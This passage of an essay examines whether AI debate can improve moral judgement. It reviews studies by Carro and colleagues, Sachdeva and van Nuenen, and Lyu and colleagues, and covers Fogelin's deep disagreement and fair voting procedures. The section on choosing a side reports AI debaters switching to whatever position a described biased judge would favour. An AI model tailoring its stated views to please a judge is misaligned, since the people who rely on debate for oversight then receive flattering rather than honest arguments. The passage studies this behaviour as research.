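An experiment can therefore detect good use of evidence in verdicts only if the rest of the case is close and the expert's evidence has something to compete with. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, signs of good or bad research methods had no effect on judgements of guilt, but the case summaries were short, the research always pointed towards innocence, and nobody argued the other side. The researchers warn against concluding that research quality is irrelevant to verdicts.

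## Moral dilemmas: disputes about values

Psychologists who stage mock trials can decide in advance which expert has the better study, but no one can say which side of a moral dilemma is right without taking a side in it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues still wanted researchers to test debate on moral questions, and asked whether a judge who starts with a mistaken moral feeling would give it up after hearing a debate. They suggested picking a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one step to two or three.

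Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate could also make a judge's bias worse. Debate should make a judge fairer if she corrects herself when someone points out her prejudice, but if she enjoys hearing it confirmed, she will reward the debater who confirms it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it, and they didn't know which side most people are on.

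Irving and Askell proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. In an earlier experiment, two economists sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the name sounded white or African American. In the proposed test, people would debate whether to call such a candidate back. Nobody knows whether the candidate deserves the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. If changing the name changes the judge's verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

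### What to measure without an answer key

The résumé test works because people already agree that a name is irrelevant. In most dilemmas, people disagree about how much each consideration matters, so researchers have no agreed answers to score the judge against.

Researchers can still check whether a verdict stays the same when they change something that shouldn't affect it, such as the order of the options. Failing such a check is evidence of bad judging, but passing it proves little, because a judge who always chose the harshest option would pass every time.

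### Choosing a side to please the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran AI debates on questions like these and measured persuasion instead of accuracy. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a patient's insurance won't pay for a life-saving operation, and the doctor has to decide whether to operate anyway and pay for the supplies.

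The researchers first asked four AI models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left only 145. The results therefore apply to dilemmas that the models answered consistently, and probably leave out many of the hardest ones.

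Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose described character clashed with the model's own view. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of revenge might face a judge described as vindictive and in favour of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

The vindictive judge was fictional, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates with instructions to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to please a biased judge, but not whether they succeed. Even trying is a problem in the debate design of Irving and colleagues, which lets both debaters choose their answers. If both can guess the judge's prejudice, both may defend it, and she never hears the other side. Carro and colleagues avoided this by assigning the opposite side to the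 second debater.

Having an opponent didn't reliably make the models stick to their own views either. Claude and Gemini switched sides more often as lone advisers, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

### The last word and the judge's own opinion

Carro and colleagues used two formats. In one, the debaters wrote at the same time. In the other, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying, and so had the last word. The judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. Each debater opened some of the debates, so a difference in ability doesn't explain this. This is clearly a fault, and we can tell without knowing the right answer, because who spoke last has no bearing on whether the doctor should operate.

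All four models won more often when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They count a debater as lying when it argues for something it doesn't believe, even if the claim is true.

A simpler explanation is that debaters won more often with their own view because it was usually also the judge's. On a typical dilemma, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, when the lowest possible figure was 50%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs had a large influence. The debaters may have mostly shared those beliefs. One dilemma, for example, asks whether a judge in court should take a bribe, and all the models presumably gave the same answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to look only at dilemmas on which the debater and the judge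 disagreed.

The models won more debates when they argued for their own view, but the quality of their arguments doesn't explain this. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

### Talking until they agree

Another approach lets the debaters try to agree without a judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. AI models decided who was at fault, using five possible verdicts: the writer, the other person, both, neither, or not enough information.

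In the main experiment, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. They had instructions to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to agree.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Dilemmas on which each model revised its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
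| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini initially disagreed but later agreed on 290 dilemmas. GPT changed its verdict on only six dilemmas in all, so Gemini must have switched to GPT's original verdict in at least 284 of the 290. GPT initially cleared the writer in about 80% of cases, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. Because GPT rarely changed its verdicts, the pair's joint verdicts became more lenient. If Gemini had been the one that rarely changed, the same exchanges would probably have ended with more people found at fault.

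GPT usually accepted Claude's verdict when the models answered in turn and Claude went first. Nearly 90% of those debates ended in the first round, compared with only about 40% when GPT went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that seeing another model choose a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by 9.2. For a verdict that GPT would otherwise have picked 20% of the time, that would mean a rise to about 70%. Seeing another model's verdict had almost no effect on Claude.

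With three models, virtually every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order could change the verdict, even though it has no bearing on whether the writer behaved badly. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer in more than 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Do shared values explain the agreement?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also examined the reasons the models gave. Another AI model labeled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The researchers measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of shared values by the total number of distinct values across both. For example, two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, have a similarity of 3/7, or about 0.43.

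This similarity rose by 30% to 60% when two models started out disagreeing and later agreed, but by only 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This may mean that the models settled their disputes by converging on the same values.

The numbers fit another reading equally well. A model that has just switched its verdict has to explain the new one, and it can borrow from the explanation its opponent has already written. The shared values would then result from the agreement rather than cause it. A further test supports this reading. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, the models cited it 20% to 40% more, but the pattern of revisions and agreements hardly changed.

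A person reading both models' explanations could at least see which value each verdict relied on. GPT's explanations appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, and Claude's to constructive dialogue and reconciliation.

### The same dilemmas, opposite lessons

People also change their moral views after talking to an AI system. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never deliberately harming someone, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots.

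In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harmful act would do too little good, so it is wrong under both principles. The standard method for separating concern for outcomes from commitment to rules uses the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first group, *i*, and in the second, *c*. Concern for outcomes is *U* = *c* − *i*, and commitment to rules is *D* = *i*/(1 − *U*). Someone who rejects 60% of the harmful acts in the first group and 90% in the second scores 0.3 for outcomes and about 0.86 for rules.

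The two groups scored about the same a week before the conversations. Afterwards, each group had moved towards its chatbot's principle, and the two differed by almost one standard deviation on both measures. Two weeks later, with no further conversations, the gaps were still 0.53 standard deviations for rules and 0.73 for outcomes.

Where the two principles conflict, at most one of them can give the right answer. If one chatbot led people towards the truth about those dilemmas, the other led a similar group away from it about as effectively. Neither the size of the change nor how long it lasted shows which group was better off. Each person heard only one side, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. Hearing both chatbots might have stopped people from moving so far in either direction, but a middle position isn't evidence of being right.

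### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue well about morality also learns to judge well. They ran the test at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. They used a logic program to check that the character in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

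For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from a given ethical viewpoint, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the winning arguments. The model was a reasonable judge of quality. It agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs of human-written arguments for which it gave the same answer in both orders.

| Test | Before training | After |
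|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way a user has framed a question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more often, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. But when two friends each described the same quarrel, it was about as likely as before to tell both that they were in the right. It also became slightly worse at the fables, the only test in the table with agreed answers. An evaluator who checked only for consistency across option orders would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved.

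The experiment used one small model, so larger ones might respond differently. The logic program could confirm that a character's two duties conflicted, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had given it no way to represent one duty as more important than the other, and more computing power wouldn't change that. They left that ranking to the model, and it is the part of a dilemma that people usually disagree about.

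### A dilemma that is partly about facts

Many moral disputes also involve facts, and a debate can help with those. In another dilemma from the set used by Carro and colleagues, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam. The student has had a hard time and must pass to move up to the next class. Suppose Alice says the teacher should report the cheating and Bob says the teacher should ignore it.

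Bob's main argument is that a student who fails will probably drop out of school. Alice can ask how he knows. The school's rules may allow a second attempt in August, which would make failing now matter much less. This is a premise about the record, which the judge can check by reading the rules. The chance that this student will drop out is a premise about probability, and figures for similar students would help to estimate it. How much fairness to the rest of the class matters compared with one student's future is a value premise.

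Two judges might care about both things but weigh them differently. The first would overlook the cheating if doing so lowered the student's risk of dropping out by at least five percentage points, while the second would require a drop of at least 25 points.

| How much overlooking it lowers the risk | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Report | Report |
| 15 points | Overlook | Overlook only if it were 25, so report |
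| 40 points | Overlook | Overlook |

If Bob claims 40 points and Alice then produces the rule about August, the true figure might turn out to be two. Both judges then say that the teacher should report the cheating, even though they still disagree about fairness. The facts settle the verdict when the figure is below both judges' thresholds or above both. Between five and 25 points, the verdict depends on which judge hears the debate, and more evidence about the student won't change that.

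A third judge might think that a teacher must never ignore cheating, whatever happens to the student. No figure would change her mind, though she would want to know whether the student really was cheating. Bob could still challenge the principle itself by asking whether she would report a child who glanced at a neighbour's paper once, the day after a parent's funeral. If she hesitates, her principle has an exception, and they can discuss how far it extends. If she would report the child without hesitation, Bob may have nothing left to appeal to.

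### Fogelin's limit on argument

The philosopher Robert Fogelin thought that some disputes reach this point because argument depends on what people already agree on. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) starts with a couple discussing the order of their errands. One wants to collect the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can give each other reasons because they already agree on a great deal, including facts about the local roads and that melted ice cream is bad. People who argue also need shared ways of settling disagreements. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up because both trust the record book.

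A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, comes from a clash between the underlying principles that normally make argument possible. It doesn't have to be heated, and neither side has to be stubborn or biased. His example is abortion. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral status of a person.

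Fogelin thought that bringing the underlying principles into the open and debating them would fail, because each principle belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living. Someone who thinks that a soul enters the fertilised egg may hold this as part of a religious tradition, not as a separate claim to test. He concluded that no rational procedure could resolve such a disagreement, and quoted Wittgenstein: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion."

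If Fogelin is right, the two sides of a moral dispute may find its crux and learn only why they can't settle it. The forecasters who disagreed about AI risk had a milder form of this problem, since they shared most of their methods but disagreed about which claims needed proof.

In a debate before a judge, unlike in Fogelin's cases, the debaters don't have to convince each other. Each needs common ground only with the judge, so a debate about abortion can end in a sincere verdict even if the debaters share no relevant principle. But the judge will find one side's reasons compelling if she already thinks that a fetus is a person, and the other side's if she doesn't, so the verdict mostly reflects the principles she held before the debate.

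### Replies to Fogelin

Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, objects that people can and do reason about underlying principles. Fogelin also traces the dispute over affirmative action to a disagreement about whether groups, as well as individuals, have moral claims. People can examine what follows from the principle that groups have such claims and compare it with similar principles. Someone who rejects it might have to say whether a country can owe compensation after everyone who did the harm has died.

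Feldman also separates what people do from what their evidence supports. People sometimes refuse to give way when they should, so a failure to agree doesn't show that a dispute has no rational resolution. They also sometimes give way when they shouldn't, and Gemini's adoption of GPT's verdicts may be an example. Henderson (2020) similarly argues in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that resolving a disagreement isn't simply a matter of reaching consensus.

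Feldman's main point is that two people can resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. If two people read equally reliable encyclopedias that name different winners of the 1955 World Series, both should suspend judgement. They then no longer disagree, although they still don't know who won. The same could be true of a moral principle when the reasons on each side are equally good.

This suggests allowing the judge in the debate game to return a verdict of "undecided". A judge who must pick a winner can't report that the arguments left the matter open, which Feldman thinks is often the rational conclusion. The extra verdict wouldn't help the teacher, because she must either report the cheating or not, and if she does nothing while she suspends judgement, Bob gets what he wanted.

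Other philosophers deny that argument requires as much common ground as Fogelin supposed. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden looks for cases, many of them Wittgenstein's own, in which reason helps resolve a deep disagreement. Another reply is that people who argue need shared rules, such as answering objections and not misquoting each other, more than they need shared beliefs. This seems right for many disputes, but in a discussion about abortion, such rules will keep people honest without supplying a premise about who counts as a person.

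### The case for a right answer

People who think moral questions have right answers can accept nearly all of this. Fogelin's examples show that some arguments fail to persuade, but arguments about plain facts can fail too. Some sceptical judges kept their false beliefs about COVID-19 after a debate, and nobody concludes from this that the questions had no right answer.

Moral arguments have also exposed mistakes. People who defended slavery claimed rights for themselves that they denied to others, and their critics were correct to call this inconsistent even where most voters disagreed. The résumé test relies on the same kind of argument. An employer who agrees that race is irrelevant has a reason to change a decision that depended on it, whatever the employer feels about the candidate.

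Irving and Askell define the right answer for a person as the one they would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding every bias. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. The definition allows for a right answer without specifying what it is. If debate brings a judge closer to reflective equilibrium, it makes her answers better, even though no experimenter can check them.

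But Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a mixture of reasoning and feeling. The order in which someone hears the arguments might affect what they conclude, as it did for the AI models. Irving and Askell also expect people to keep disagreeing at reflective equilibrium, both within and between cultures. If the definition gives different answers for different people, each person can use it to work out what they would think, but a school or a government can't use it to decide what to do when people disagree.

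### The case for a fair procedure

Others conclude that a value conflict calls for a fair way of deciding instead of a verdict about who is right. A family that can't agree about whether an 84-year-old should drive could vote, or it could negotiate a compromise such as short trips in daylight. The losers in a vote can still believe they were right, as long as they accept that the decision was made fairly.

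A family's vote has authority because it counts everyone, and it doesn't need to be accurate in the way that the judges' combined verdicts did in the debate experiments. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts on science claims in 2026, the vote was useful because it was right more often than one judge, which they could check against the known answers.

Fair procedures have faults of their own. Suppose three relatives rank the options for the old man as follows.

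| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Stop driving | Daylight only | No change |
| Ben | Daylight only | No change | Stop driving |
| Cara | No change | Stop driving | Daylight only |

Two of the three prefer stopping to daylight only, two prefer daylight only to no change, and two prefer no change to stopping. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. A debate has the same kind of fault if its outcome depends on who speaks last.

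A compromise can avoid this if everyone finds one option tolerable, but it tends to favour whoever can most easily walk away. Some disputes also have no halfway point. Choosing a procedure requires value premises too. The family must decide whether the father gets a vote, and whether the neighbours' children, who would be at risk on the road, should be represented. Someone who believes moral questions have right answers can point out that "everyone affected should count" is a moral claim, and that its supporters seem to think it is correct.

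The supporters can reply that people need far less agreement to accept a procedure than to settle every question they might use it for. Both sides of the family's argument think they are right, so "do whatever is right" doesn't tell them how to proceed. Each view is more convincing in a different kind of case. A majority vote to ignore applicants with African American names would not make that fair, but two parents who disagree about how strict to be with a teenager may have no better option than to compromise.

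Debate can help before a vote or a negotiation by establishing how the father's new tablets affect his reactions and whether a bus would get him to the shops, so that the family votes only on the remaining disagreement. Irving and Askell suggest something similar for AI systems. When a question turns on a disagreement between people, the system should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back for people to discuss.

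They describe inaction as a usually safe fallback, but note that a driver whose brakes have failed must still swerve one way or the other. Inaction can also favour one side. In the family's case, the father keeps driving while they discuss it. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot made people more committed to moral rules, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of 11 new policies, from mandatory vaccination to gun restrictions. The chatbot had not mentioned any of the policies. The researchers think its users had become more wary of taking part in something that might be wrong, which favours leaving things as they are.
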